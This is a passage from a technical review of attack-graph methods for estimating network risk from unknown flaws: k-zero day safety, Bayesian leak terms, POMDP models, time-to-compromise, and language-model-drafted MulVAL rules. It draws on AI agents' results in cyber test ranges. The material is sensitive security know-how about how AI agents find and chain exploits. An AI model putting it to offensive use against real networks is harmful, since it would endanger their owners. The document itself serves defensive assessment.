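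### What counts as one vulnerability

One flaw in a widely used program can open many machines, so the number of steps in an attack can exceed the number of flaws it needs. Wang and colleagues therefore define a relation between hypothetical exploits. Two exploits are related, and should count only once, in either of these cases:

- They use the same zero-day vulnerability, for example in the same software on two hosts.
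- One attacks a service and the other is an escalation on the same host, and taking over the service already gives the intruder the higher privilege because nothing isolates the service from the rest of the machine.

For an attack sequence q, let D(q) be the largest number of hypothetical exploits in q of which no two are related. For an asset a,

k(a) = the minimum of D(q) over all attack sequences q that reach a.

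If known flaws are enough to reach the asset, k is 0, and if no sequence reaches it even with the hypothetical edges, k is infinite. The measure's name can cause an off-by-one error. When k is 2, no single zero-day vulnerability is enough, so the asset is "1-zero day safe" under the strict definition, but the paper also calls it "2-zero day safe". An assessor can avoid the ambiguity by stating how many zero-day vulnerabilities an attack needs.

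When there are several assets, the paper averages their values of k, weighted by each asset's worth. This average can hide a weak point. If two equally valuable assets have k values of 1 and 5, the average is 3, even though a single flaw exposes the first.

### Two policies that look equally secure

The main example in the paper has an attacker on host 0, outside the network, and two internal machines. Host 1 runs a web server and ssh, a service for remote logins. Host 2 runs only ssh. A firewall blocks incoming connections to host 2 but lets outsiders contact host 1. The asset is root access on host 2.

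Host 1 also has its own packet filter, iptables. The first policy accepts every request. The second allows only certain addresses to contact ssh on host 1, and host 0 is not among them. No service has a known flaw, so a conventional attack graph shows no route to host 2 under either policy. An administrator who relied on the graph would prefer the first policy, which takes no work to set up.

The table gives the number of different zero-day vulnerabilities that each route needs.

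| Route to root access on host 2 | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ssh on host 1, then the same ssh flaw on host 2 | 1 | 2, because the attacker first has to get past iptables |
| Firewall, then ssh on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
| k | 1 | 2 |

Under the first policy, one ssh flaw opens both machines. The second policy forces the attacker to find another flaw as well.

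Taken literally, the formula for D(q) returns 2 for the double ssh attack instead of the intended 1, which would make the policies look equal again. The paper does not discuss this problem. The exploit on host 2 is related both to the exploit on host 1, which uses the same flaw, and to the escalation to root on host 2, because nothing isolates ssh there. But the exploit on host 1 and the escalation on host 2 are not related to each other, so the formula selects both. A program can get the intended result by first dropping each escalation that another exploit in the sequence already supplies, and then counting the distinct vulnerabilities.

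### Why finding k is hard and testing a small k is not

Wang and colleagues compute k by working backward from the asset. They replace each condition with the alternative exploits that produce it, and each exploit with itself and its preconditions, until only exploits remain. They then rewrite the result as a list of alternatives, each a minimal set of exploits that together reach the asset, and take the smallest count. If an attack needs 30 conditions and the intruder can obtain each in two independent ways, the list has 2^30 entries, more than a billion.

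Using the fewest flaws for each condition separately may not give the smallest total, because one flaw can supply several conditions. Suppose an attack needs two conditions, and flaw A or flaw C supplies the first, while flaw B or flaw C supplies the second. Each condition takes one flaw either way, but the total is one only if the intruder uses C for both.

The paper proves that finding k is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast on every graph probably doesn't exist. The proof starts from the problem of finding the attack with the fewest steps, which is known to be hard. It adds a hypothetical exploit before each known step. The step requires that exploit, which has no other use, and each exploit uses a different flaw. An attack then needs exactly as many zero-day vulnerabilities as it has known steps, so a fast method for finding k would also find the shortest attack.

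Assessors often need to know only whether k reaches some small threshold, such as 3. The paper checks this with a forward search that abandons a branch once it has used that many distinct vulnerabilities. With 100 hypothetical vulnerabilities there are 4,950 pairs, and an ordinary monotonic analysis can show whether each pair makes the asset reachable. If no pair does, k is at least 3. Checking for a threshold of 4 means testing 161,700 triples. For any fixed threshold, the work grows polynomially with the size of the graph, whereas 100 vulnerabilities have about 10^30 possible subsets.

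There is also a special case in which the paper finds k itself quickly, by treating it as the length of a shortest path. It relies on two conditions:

- Steps that need several things at once need them on the same host or within a small group of hosts. This holds if intruders use each machine as a stepping stone and need only a privilege on it to attack the next.
- The same flaw recurs only within a host or small group. The algorithm then has to remember only the few flaws that might come up again later on the path, and can replace the rest with a number.

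The running time is then roughly proportional to the fourth power of the number of hosts times the number of hypothetical exploits. Real networks can violate both conditions. A login that needs both a password stolen from one machine and a network position on another violates the first, and an organization that runs the same ssh software everywhere violates the second.

These methods start from a complete graph, which can be too large to build. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2013), build only the parts they need. They first check whether k reaches a required minimum, extending attacks forward from the initial conditions and dropping each one once it has used too many flaws. If it does, they look for an upper bound on k by keeping only the few most promising attacks at each point. They compute the exact k only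 if the upper bound is small enough for this to be practical, reusing the partial graph from the earlier steps.

In their experiments, checking whether an attack needs at least three hypothetical vulnerabilities took about 20 seconds on a graph with 80,000 nodes, and in most cases the program generated less than half of the graph. The upper bound averaged about 1.4 times the true k when the program kept only one partial attack at each point, and it got closer to k when the program kept more. This comparison used graphs with at most 341 nodes, which were small enough to find the true k by brute force.

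An upper bound that is too high makes the network look safer than it is. In the example with two ssh services, the algorithm may follow the route through the firewall first and return 2, although one flaw is enough. An assessor who wants to claim that an agent needs at least a certain number of flaws should therefore use the lower bound.

### Security measures that do not raise k

Wang and colleagues apply the measure to several small networks of their own design. They find that some common security measures don't change k and that others reduce it.

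| Change to the network | k before | k after |
|---|---|---|
| Use different software on three web servers that all lead to the asset | 2 | 2 |
| Use different file-transfer software on two intermediate hosts | 3 | 3 |
| Leave an unnecessary remote-login service running on an administrator's machine | 4 | 4 |
| Leave the same service running with a known flaw | 4 | 3 |
| Let a known flaw into a file-transfer server near the entrance | 4 | 4 |
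| Place a backup server where one file-sharing flaw opens both it and the original | 2 | 2 |
| Place the backup within reach of a web server with a known flaw, and let the backup contact the original | 2 | 1 |
| Place the backup behind a host that takes another flaw to compromise | 2 | 3 |
| Move a host with a flawed personal firewall behind a network firewall | 3 | 2 |

The three web servers offer parallel ways in, so the shortest attack uses only one of them and it makes no difference what the others run. The known flaw in the file-transfer server has no effect because the shortest attack can bypass that machine, so patching it would not raise k either. Moving the host with the flawed firewall backfires because it can then contact another web server, which opens a shorter route. (The text gives the starting value for this last case as two, but each of the attack sequences it lists contains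 three different unknown flaws, which also fits the decrease of one that it reports.)

The backup results assume that the attacker must compromise both copies, for example to destroy the data. An attacker who wants to read the data needs only one copy, so adding a backup either lowers k or leaves it unchanged, unless the administrators also tighten something else.

The final case is Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems and used four zero-day vulnerabilities to spread. It is good evidence that a determined attacker may have several at once. Three of its methods of spreading between Windows machines used network services, which the model represents directly. Another used USB drives, and the model can include this method only as a user mistake that gives the attacker an initial privilege.

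None of these cases tests whether networks with a higher k suffer fewer intrusions. Wang and colleagues list this evaluation as future work because it would require both attack records and detailed configurations of the networks involved.

### Other ways to add unknown flaws

MulVAL can answer the narrower question of whether a network would stay secure if it had particular invented flaws. The analyst adds an invented flaw to the fact base, states which program has it and what it does, and runs the rules again. The 2005 paper gives the example of two new security advisories arriving the next day. Because the analyst chooses the effect, the flaw can also be one that works only from a local account, such as an unknown flaw in an operating system's kernel. Testing all pairs or triples of invented flaws takes about as many runs as testing a fixed k.

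NetSPA, an attack-graph tool from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, makes a "worst-case assumption" about the flaws a scanner reports. As Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, the tool assumes that an attacker who can reach a vulnerable service will succeed, whatever the attacker's skill and however difficult the exploit. They adopted this assumption because vulnerability databases lacked reliable details, and they cite an analysis that found roughly 70% of the flaws announced in the first half of 2004 easy to exploit. The assumption fills in missing preconditions for reported flaws but adds no edges for zero-day vulnerabilities.

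A later paper from NetSPA's developers, *Modeling modern network attacks and countermeasures using attack graphs* (Ingols, Chu and colleagues, 2009), does consider zero-day vulnerabilities. According to Wang and colleagues, it ranks the applications in a network by how serious a single zero-day vulnerability in each would be. The ranking helps an administrator decide which application to isolate first, but it does not count how many flaws an attack needs.

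*Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks* (Janse van Rensburg, 2018) uses no vulnerability data. Its method takes a list of hosts and of which hosts can communicate, and treats every connection to a device as a possible flaw. It adds three kinds of edge: from a network to each host on it, from a compromised host to the networks it belongs to, and between levels of access on one host. Some edges are trivial, since an intruder with full control of a machine can already use its network connection, but the others need an exploit.

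The resulting graph should contain every edge that a conventional graph of the same hosts would have, apart from differences in detail. It does not need a list of services, and it treats access to a network as a separate condition. It can therefore represent a case from the thesis in which a smart light bulb leaked its Wi-Fi network's password. Wang and colleagues' generic exploit gives a privilege on a host but does not give access to a network.

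Adding hypothetical vulnerabilities makes almost everything in the graph reachable. Janse van Rensburg points out that a path in this graph represents possible communication more than possible exploitation, so existing methods of analysis would severely underestimate the network's security. One flaw in the thesis's collection gave the attacker access to a user's Google account, but Janse van Rensburg left further attacks with that account out of the model's scope.

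| Approach | What the analyst has to supply | Unknown flaws it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-zero day safety | services, connections, privileges, known flaws | one in every listed service, plus escalations | number of flaws needed |
| Invented flaws in MulVAL | the usual facts, plus each flaw and its effect | those the analyst adds | reachable or not |
| NetSPA's worst-case assumption | scan results, firewall rules, network layout | none | hosts the attacker can compromise |
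| Graph from connections alone | hosts and connections | one on every listed connection | map of where attacks could occur |

### Attacks that need no listed service

The hypothetical edges weaken the closed-world assumption only for flaws in listed services. Suppose the payroll network's administrators have patched the web server. An intruder now needs a zero-day vulnerability in its software to get in, and the rest of the route works as before, so the graph gives k = 1. But the real backup server accepts connections from the internet and takes the same password. The graph has no edge for this login, and adding hypothetical flaws in listed services does not create one. An intruder who phishes that password can log in to the backup server and read the saved copy without exploiting any software flaw, so the true value of k is 0.

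An analyst can account for stolen credentials by giving the intruder a starting privilege on a chosen host. In the ssh example, doing this on host 1 lowers k from 2 to 1 under the second policy, because only ssh on host 2 remains to be attacked. But the analyst has to decide which hosts get this privilege. Wang and colleagues note that if every host might have an insider, no network passes even the weakest test, and the result is useless for choosing between designs.

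Janse van Rensburg's method also has trouble with credentials. It assumes that each exploit needs only one condition, to keep its graphs small. Most of the ten published flaws examined in detail in the thesis fit this assumption, but attacks that need both a login and network access may not. For these, Janse van Rensburg suggests modelling only the condition that is harder to satisfy, or treating either one as enough. Treating either as enough tends to overstate what the attacker can do. Modelling only the harder condition can also overstate it, but is reasonable when the easier condition almost always holds, as network access does for a public website.

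An unknown connection between two hosts makes k too high even if the graph contains both. In AISI's Zero Energy range, a misconfigured router let the agents contact protected services directly. In a graph based on the intended design, an attack would have needed at least one flaw to get past the outer defences, but the agents needed none.

The generic exploit also does not cover attacks on software that receives files, such as a browser or document reader, because such software is not a service listening for connections. The browser attack that OpenAI reported works when a user opens the intruder's file. An analyst can include it as a user mistake, but the attack then adds nothing to k, even though it uses a flaw in the browser.

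Gaps in the data on known flaws have a similar effect. If a scanner misses a published flaw in a listed service, as happened in the Swedish exercise, the graph still includes the route because it contains a hypothetical edge for that service. But the step is counted as needing one zero-day vulnerability, even though a public exploit makes it possible. An assessor should therefore audit the known edges before relying on k.

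An infinite k is no more reliable than any other "not reachable" result, but a finite k gives a more specific prediction that a test can contradict. If an agent reaches an asset using fewer than k distinct zero-day vulnerabilities, the graph has omitted something the agent used. If the agent uses k or more, the graph may still be incomplete, because the agent may have missed a route that needs fewer.

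### When unknown flaws become cheap

The count is informative only if each additional flaw is a serious obstacle. In the 2010 version, Wang and colleagues observe that the likelihood of having all the necessary flaws would fall exponentially with their number if the flaws were independent and equally likely. Because they consider the discovery of flaws too chaotic to model, their measure relies only on the weaker claim that more flaws are harder to obtain than fewer. They also argue that each zero-day vulnerability has a limited life before somebody discloses and fixes it, so an attacker will rarely have several ready at once.

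Invented numbers can show how much protection is gained when an attack needs one more flaw. Suppose there is only one route, and an agent finds each flaw it needs with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Probability of finding each flaw | One needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 73% |

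Needing two flaws instead of one makes success 20 times less likely at a probability of 0.05 per flaw, but only halves the chance at 0.5. Keeping the stronger agent's chance below 0.25% would mean requiring nine different flaws, while the highest k in the paper's case studies is four. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring a larger k when more zero-day vulnerabilities are available, but few networks have nine separate barriers.

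Alternative routes reduce the protection further. Under the second firewall policy, every attack needs the ssh flaw plus a flaw in any one of three other programs (the web server, iptables or the firewall). If the agent finds each flaw with probability 0.05, its chance of success is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95³), or about 0.7%, which is only seven times lower than the 5% under the first policy. If it finds each with probability 0.5, its chance falls from 50% to 44%, so the additional rule barely hinders it.

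Independence is also doubtful, because the same agent looks for all the flaws. Suppose the assessor thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of finding each flaw, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance of finding one flaw is 50%. If the flaws were independent, the chance of finding two would be 25%, but here it is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. Finding the first flaw is evidence that the agent is strong and will probably find the second. Shared code has a similar effect, since two services that look different may use the same library and have the same flaw.

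The argument from limited lifetimes is also weaker for an agent that can find a flaw within hours, because it doesn't need a stock of flaws before it starts. It can take over the first machine, look for the next flaw from there, and continue for as long as it keeps its access. Its success then depends on how long each discovery takes compared with how quickly the defenders respond, and k doesn't measure either of these times.

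### When k can still rank designs

A defender of the measure can reply that Wang and colleagues use k to compare designs and never meant it as a probability. An assessor may still prefer a network where an attack needs two flaws to one where it needs only one, even if neither network is safe.

This reply is correct for the two firewall policies. Every set of flaws that defeats the second policy includes the ssh flaw, which by itself defeats the first. The second policy is therefore at least as safe against any agent, however likely the flaws are and however strongly they depend on one another. In general, one design is at least as safe as another if every set of flaws that breaks it also breaks the other. Administrators can expect this when they add a barrier to existing routes without creating new ones.

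Without such a relationship, a higher k may belong to the less secure design, partly because flaws differ in difficulty, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven results on FrontierCyber showed. Suppose an attack on one design needs a single flaw in a hardened gateway, which an agent finds with probability 0.05, and an attack on another needs two flaws in ordinary web applications, each found with probability 0.5. The second design has the higher k, but the agent succeeds against it 25% of the time, compared with 5% for the first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all unknown flaws as equally likely and suggest adding weights.

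The other reason is that k depends only on the route that needs the fewest vulnerabilities, not on how many routes there are. If the three web servers in the case study all run the same software, the agent needs a flaw in that particular product, but if they run three different products, a flaw in any of them is enough. If the chance of finding a flaw is 5% for each product, using three products raises the chance of getting through this layer from 5% to 14%, although k stays at 2.

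As agents improve, a design with a higher k can become less secure than one with a lower k if it has more routes. Suppose one design has a single route that needs one flaw, and another has ten routes that each need two flaws, with no flaw shared between routes. If an agent finds each flaw independently with probability 0.05, it succeeds against the first design 5% of the time and against the second about 2.5% of the time, as their values of k would suggest. If that probability rises to 0.3, the agent succeeds 30% of the time against the first and about 61% of the time against the second, although k is unchanged for both.

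An assessor can guard against such mistakes by reporting the minimal sets of flaws along with k, or at least the smallest ones if the full list is too long. If the complete lists show that every set that breaks one design also breaks the other, then within the limits of the graph, the ranking holds for any agent. Otherwise, the assessor needs to estimate how likely the agent is to find each flaw, the kind of input Bayesian attack graphs use.

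## Assigning probabilities to steps nobody has described

A Bayesian attack graph gives each condition a probability instead of marking it reachable or unreachable. It is a kind of Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends only on its direct causes. The modeller can give a probability above zero to an unlisted step, which an ordinary attack graph treats as impossible.

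### The leak term

Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, use two rules to work out these probabilities. If a condition needs several causes together, its probability is zero unless the attacker holds all of them. If the attacker does, it is the product of the probabilities of exploiting the flaws involved. If any one cause is enough, they use a formula called noisy-OR. The attacker fails to gain the condition only if every available step fails, so for independent steps

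P(condition) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_j),

where p_j is the probability that step j succeeds, and the product covers the steps whose preconditions the attacker has met. If there are no such steps, the probability is zero, which is the closed-world assumption in numerical form.

A leak term replaces that zero. It is the probability ℓ that the attacker gains the condition through a cause missing from the graph:

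P(condition) = 1 − (1 − ℓ) · ∏(1 − p_j).

If no listed step is available, the result is ℓ. If one listed step is available and succeeds half the time, and the leak is 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Muñoz-González and colleagues leave zero-day vulnerabilities, social engineering and insider attacks out of their main model. They suggest adding them through an extra node that has no causes and connects to every condition. If that node is always true, the probability on each connection acts as a leak. Their paper also has a formula of the same form as the one above, but its extra term is the error rate of an intrusion detector.

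A leak of this kind has no preconditions, so it can take an attacker straight from the internet to an inner server. This suits phishing or a forgotten connection. For an unknown flaw that works only from a neighbouring machine, the modeller can instead add a hypothetical edge with that precondition, as k-zero day safety does, and give it a probability.

### How a leak changes the choice of defence

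The invented payroll network can be reduced to three conditions: control of the web server, control of the backup server, and access to the payroll file. As before, the attacker takes over the web server with probability 0.9, and the three steps from there to the file all succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Control of the backup server gives access to the file with probability 0.9, but no listed step gives control of the backup server. If both servers have the same leak ℓ and the file has none, then

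- P(web server) = 1 − (1 − ℓ) × 0.1
- P(backup server) = ℓ
- P(file) = 1 − (1 − 0.36 · P(web server)) × (1 − 0.9 · P(backup server)).

Suppose the administrators have time for only one defence. They can patch the web server, which removes the listed flaw, or delete the saved copy of the file from the backup server. The table gives the attacker's chance of reaching the file.

| Leak on each server | No new defence | Patch the web server | Delete the saved copy |
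|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4% | 0% | 32.4% |
| 0.1 | 38.8% | 12.3% | 32.8% |
| 0.4 | 57.7% | 45.2% | 33.8% |

With no leak, patching looks perfect and deleting the copy looks useless, because the graph contains no way to take over the backup server. Patching is still clearly better at a leak of 0.1, and the two defences are equally good at about 0.29. At 0.4, deleting the copy is better, because the attacker is quite likely to take over the backup server by a route nobody listed.

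The leak's position matters as well as its size. A single leak at the target, the payroll file, would raise every figure in the table but would not help an analyst choose a defence, because neither defence affects the leak and their ranking would stay the same.

The multiplication is exact here because the two routes share only a starting point that is certain. Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* that multiplying gives only an approximation when routes branch and rejoin, because their probabilities are then no longer independent. Exact methods exist for such graphs, but listing every combination soon becomes impractical. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that the full table for 40 conditions would take 8,192 gigabytes. Their more efficient method handles graphs with hundreds of nodes.

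### Assumptions that an AI agent can break

Adding a leak does not change the other assumptions in the model. Muñoz-González and colleagues state three about the attacker:

- Exploiting a flaw on one host does not change the odds of exploiting the same or a similar flaw on another.
- The odds stay constant during the attack, so the attacker does not improve.
- All attackers have the same skills and preferences.

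When an agent can reuse a flaw, its chances of breaking into different hosts are not independent. Suppose two servers run the same software, and the agent has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that opens both. Its chance of success is then 50%, whether it needs both servers or only one. Treating the servers as independent would give 25% if it needs both, which understates the risk, and 75% if either is enough, which overstates it.

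An agent that learns during a run breaks the assumption of constant probabilities. Muñoz-González and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the probabilities change over days or weeks, so an analyst can recompute the graph. But in AISI's Zero Energy range, agents tested hypotheses about unfamiliar services within a single run. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 regardless of earlier attempts, five attempts give a 41% chance of at least one success. If each failure teaches the agent enough to add 0.1 to its probability of success on the next attempt, that chance rises to 85%.

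Differences in skill are easier to handle, because an assessor can use separate probabilities for each agent. Errors arise when the assessor reuses one agent's probabilities for another.

The assessor may also be unsure how skilled a particular agent is. Some earlier models represent the attacker's capability by giving the starting node a probability below one. Muñoz-González and colleagues object that evidence of a break-in on one branch then misleadingly raises the estimates on unrelated branches. For a single agent of unknown skill, however, some increase is justified, since each success is evidence that the agent is skilled. A separate skill variable, connected to every step that depends on skill, would represent this more accurately than the starting node.

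Their experiments measured computing time and memory, mostly on artificial graphs with random probabilities, so they do not show how much these assumptions distort a prediction.

### Uncertainty about a host's configuration

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, assign probabilities to the possible configurations of a machine instead of to individual steps. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an attacker cannot see the full state of the system and updates its beliefs after each action. The machine's configuration determines whether an exploit works, so the attacker is uncertain only about which configuration the machine has.

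In their example, an attacker knows one exploit for an antivirus program and one for a management program. Both exploits fail if a memory protection is on. Each program may be absent, present but safe, or present and vulnerable, and the protection may be on or off, which makes 18 configurations. A successful attack earns 100 points, and each action subtracts 10.

After a scan suggests that the antivirus program is present, the exploit for the management program has about a 20% chance of working. Its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 points, so it is worth trying. If the antivirus exploit has failed, the memory protection is probably on. The management exploit's chance of working then falls to about 5%, its expected value is −5 points, and the attacker gives up. A Bayesian attack graph with independent steps would leave out this connection between the two exploits.

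The model still makes a closed-world assumption about the list of configurations. A configuration not on the list has an initial probability of zero, and no observation can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability by the strength of the evidence. If the attacker sees something that is impossible under every listed configuration, the calculation divides by zero, which at least shows that the list was incomplete. A modeller could add an entry for "any other configuration", but would then have to guess how likely each exploit is to work there, which is the same guess as choosing a leak.

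The initial probabilities are also hard to justify. Sarraute and colleagues assume that the previous penetration test revealed every configuration perfectly, and then simulate the software updates since that test. They describe their model of updates as reasonable but not realistic. Hoffmann later suggested using the output of common scanning scripts, but considered where the initial distribution should come from "still wide open".

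An assessor also has to decide whose uncertainty the distribution describes. In this model it describes the attacker's, so an assessor who knows exactly what a host runs can still use the distribution to predict what an agent without that knowledge will try. A leak, by contrast, describes the modeller's uncertainty about whether the graph is complete.

### Estimating time instead of probability

Time-to-compromise models estimate how long an attacker needs to gain a privilege. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, include undiscovered flaws explicitly. They distinguish three situations: the attacker has a working exploit for a known flaw, the attacker knows of a flaw but has no exploit, or the attacker has to find a new flaw or wait for one to appear. For a new flaw, the expected time in days is

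t = (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8,

where f is the share of flaws that an attacker of a given skill can exploit. The figure of 30.42 days is the average time between new flaws, and 5.8 days is the average time from a flaw's announcement to a working exploit.

| Attacker | Share of flaws the attacker can exploit | Expected time with a new flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 193 days |
| Beginner | 30% | 92 days |
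| Intermediate | 55% | 46 days |
| Expert | 100% | 21 days |

The shares come from one expert's assessment of 20 flaws, and McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated some of their assumptions. The model is still useful as a warning against judging security by the number of known flaws. In their case study of an industrial control system, security improvements removed 86% of the known flaws, but the expected time to compromise the component on the main attack path rose by only 13% to 30%.

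The table is out of date for AI agents. The operating-system attack that OpenAI reported took GPT-6 Astra less than 12 hours, about one fortieth of the 21 days that McQueen and colleagues' model gives an expert. A single result cannot establish a new average, but it casts doubt on a simplification in their model. They count the search for new flaws only when the attacker cannot use a known one, because they expect the search to be much slower. An agent that finds a new flaw in hours may do so before it has made a known one work.

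The Meta Attack Language (MAL), which Johnson, Lagerström and Ekstedt (2018) introduced in *A Meta Language for Threat Modeling and Attack Simulations*, also lets a modeller give each attack step a probability distribution over the time it takes. The modeller defines the types of assets and the attack steps against them. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) turns such models into simulations in which agents can attack or defend a network.

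Nyberg and colleagues modeled a test network of 37 virtual machines. They could not derive vulnerabilities from their inventory data, so they assumed one for every host. They do not present these as undiscovered flaws, but the effect resembles that of adding hypothetical edges to an attack graph. They then trained an attacking agent, which reached its targets with far fewer wasted steps than simple search methods. The agent tended to prefer the route through the assumed vulnerabilities, which took less time in the model and gave defenders fewer signs to notice, so the assumption helped determine how the agent behaved. Nyberg and colleagues did not test whether the simulator predicts attacks on the test network itself.

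### Whether the numbers mean anything

A critic can object that a leak is an invented number presented as a measurement. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that another model asks the network administrator to estimate the probability of a zero-day attack, which they say "is not a trivial task". *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) likewise notes that adding an extra path to each condition is easy, but finding a reasonable probability for it is hard. In the payroll example, all the risk remaining after patching comes from the leak, so the assessor's guess determines whether the answer is 12% or 45%.

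The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the network. If an attacker can reach the target from any of ten conditions, each with an independent leak of 0.01, the leaks alone give about a 10% chance of success. If another modeller divides the same network into 100 such conditions and keeps the same leak, the chance is about 63%. To avoid this, a modeller can set a total leak for each host and then divide it among that host's conditions.

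Leaving out the leak is still a guess, however, because it sets the leak to exactly zero. For most networks, zero is harder to defend than a small positive number. The probabilities of the listed steps are uncertain too. Researchers often derive them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, although Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that its scores measure a flaw's impact, not its chance of being exploited. In their example, they use the part of the score that concerns ease of exploitation and reduce any value of 1.0 to 0.95 because an attacker could still fail.

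An explicit number also lets the assessor test how much the guess matters. Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021), in *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, show that the probability of reaching a target changes linearly with the probability of any single input, so the assessor can find the slope from two calculations, one with the input true and one with it false. In their example of a small business network, the slope is 0.778 for a flaw in the database server and 0.008 for a connection between the workstations and the web server. An error of ten percentage points in the first estimate therefore changes the result by almost eight points, while the same error in the second changes it by less than a tenth of a point.

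In the payroll network, starting with no leaks, adding a leak of 0.1 to the backup server raises the total risk by 6.1 percentage points. Adding the same leak to the web server raises it by only 0.4 points, because the attacker will probably take over that server anyway. An assessor with limited time should therefore look for unlisted ways into the backup server, even without knowing the true size of either leak.

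The meaning of the number matters most when an agent can make many attempts. A leak of 0.1 might mean that an unlisted step has a 10% chance of existing and the agent will certainly find it if it does. Ten runs on the same network then still have only a 10% chance of producing a success. Or it could mean that the step certainly exists and the agent finds it in one run out of ten. Ten independent runs then have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Agents are easy to run repeatedly, so an assessor should estimate the probability that a step exists separately from the probability that the agent would find it.

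### Data for the leak

Past attacks can provide a rough value for the leak. In the Swedish exercise, attackers took over 29% of the supposedly safe machines, which corresponds to a leak of 0.29 for full control of a machine there. The two payroll defences are equally good at the same value only by coincidence. The figure includes errors caused by the tool's wrong postconditions, so correcting those would lower it. It also comes from two human teams that used only public exploits, so it does not measure the leak for an agent that finds zero-day vulnerabilities.

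Tests of flaw-finding can help assessors estimate the probability of unlisted steps that exploit software flaws. GPT-6 Astra's success on FrontierCyber varied widely with the difficulty of the target, so an assessor should choose a leak probability that reflects how well protected each product is. Even for the hardest group, a leak probability of zero would be too confident, because the 95% Wilson interval for no successes in seven attempts extends to 35%. These results also leave out steps that need no software flaw, such as using stolen passwords or forgotten connections. Runs on a complete network, in which assessors record every unlisted step, would cover more of these.

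Public records of vulnerabilities are less useful than they seem because they show when people reported flaws, not how many remain undiscovered. RAND researchers collected data on thousands of published flaws and found that the time between a flaw's introduction and its detection was often unknown.

With data this thin, an assessor should report a range instead of a single probability. For the payroll network, the report could give the total risk as 32% with no leak and 58% with a leak of 0.4, and explain why the assessor chose 0.4 as the upper limit. It should also state that patching is the better defence if the leak is below about 0.29. If the plausible range includes that value, the assessor cannot tell from the data which defence is better, and the administrators have good reason to do both or to investigate the backup server before choosing.

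## Using language models to propose missing steps

A leak gives the probability that an attacker gains a condition through some unlisted step, but it doesn't identify the step. A language model, trained on a large body of published writing about attacks, can propose one. This could shorten delays like the two and a half years BloodHound's users waited for an edge for ESC1. Whether the proposals improve a graph depends on how many of them are real steps and how many real steps they leave out.

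### Rules drafted from published techniques

Stevanovic and Wachter used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o to draft MulVAL rules from written descriptions of attacks. Each rule in the upper layer of their rule base represents one ATT&CK technique. These techniques are too abstract to match a scanner's findings, so a lower layer describes concrete web flaws from the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks, and connecting rules link the two layers. The models had to reuse a vocabulary of conditions that the researchers had reviewed, and could add a condition only when strictly necessary. Otherwise, one rule might produce "login obtained" while another required "account access", and the engine would treat the conditions as unrelated and never join the two steps.

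The language models run only before a target is examined. Trivy then scans the target for known flaws and unsafe settings, Semgrep for risky patterns in source code, and Nmap for network services. A program translates their findings into facts, from which MulVAL's engine derives the attack paths. The median time was 24.9 seconds for a whole task and 2.7 seconds for the derivation alone.

An analyst can trace each path back to the rules and facts behind it, which is much harder when a plan exists only in an agent's running text. But a path is just as easy to trace when one of its rules is false. Stevanovic and Wachter inspected the web rules by hand. They had no automatic test of whether a rule describes a real attack, and they left measuring the rules' accuracy to later work.

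### Why reaching the goal proves so little

The 54 CyBench tasks come from hacking competitions in which players look for a hidden flag. Stevanovic and Wachter used the source code and published solutions to work out which kinds of flaw each solution requires. Nearly every graph contained either everything an attacker needs or none of it, so the average coverage of 53.7% does not describe a typical graph.

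| Kinds of flaw the solution requires | Tasks | All in the graph | One of two in the graph | None in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 27 | not applicable | 23 |
| Two | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A task counted as reachable if at least one path in its graph ended in a compromise of any kind, and all 54 tasks met this criterion. In 24 of them, none of the paths that ended in a compromise involved any kind of flaw used in the task's solution. Because every task has a solution, a rule base that derived a compromise from any open web port would also have scored 100%. A more informative test would add versions of the same applications with their flaws fixed and count how many of those the graph still marks as reachable.

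Coverage is a stricter measure but still lenient. A kind of flaw counts as covered if it appears anywhere in the paths, even with the wrong preconditions. If a solution combines two flaws, they may appear in separate paths. Some of the 28 graphs with full coverage may therefore lack the actual solution.

The types of step most often missing were cross-site scripting, which plants a script in a page that other people view (6 tasks), bypassing a login (4), and reading files outside the permitted folder (3). All three are familiar to web testers, so the models' knowledge is probably not the main limit. Stevanovic and Wachter suspect gaps in the rules or in the translation of Semgrep's findings, but they did not trace individual misses to a cause, which an audit of a conventional graph would do. They also had no hand-written rule base for comparison, so their results can't show whether the models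 wrote better or worse rules than a person would have. A newer model might write better rules, but it could not make up for evidence that the scanners never collected.

### False paths and unrecorded alternatives

Stevanovic and Wachter call paths that match none of the required kinds of flaw "noise paths". On average, 83.9% of the paths in a task's graph were noise. This includes 24 tasks with no coverage, where every path is noise by definition, so the average for the other 30 was about 71%. Even graphs that contained part of the solution usually had far more noise paths than matching ones.

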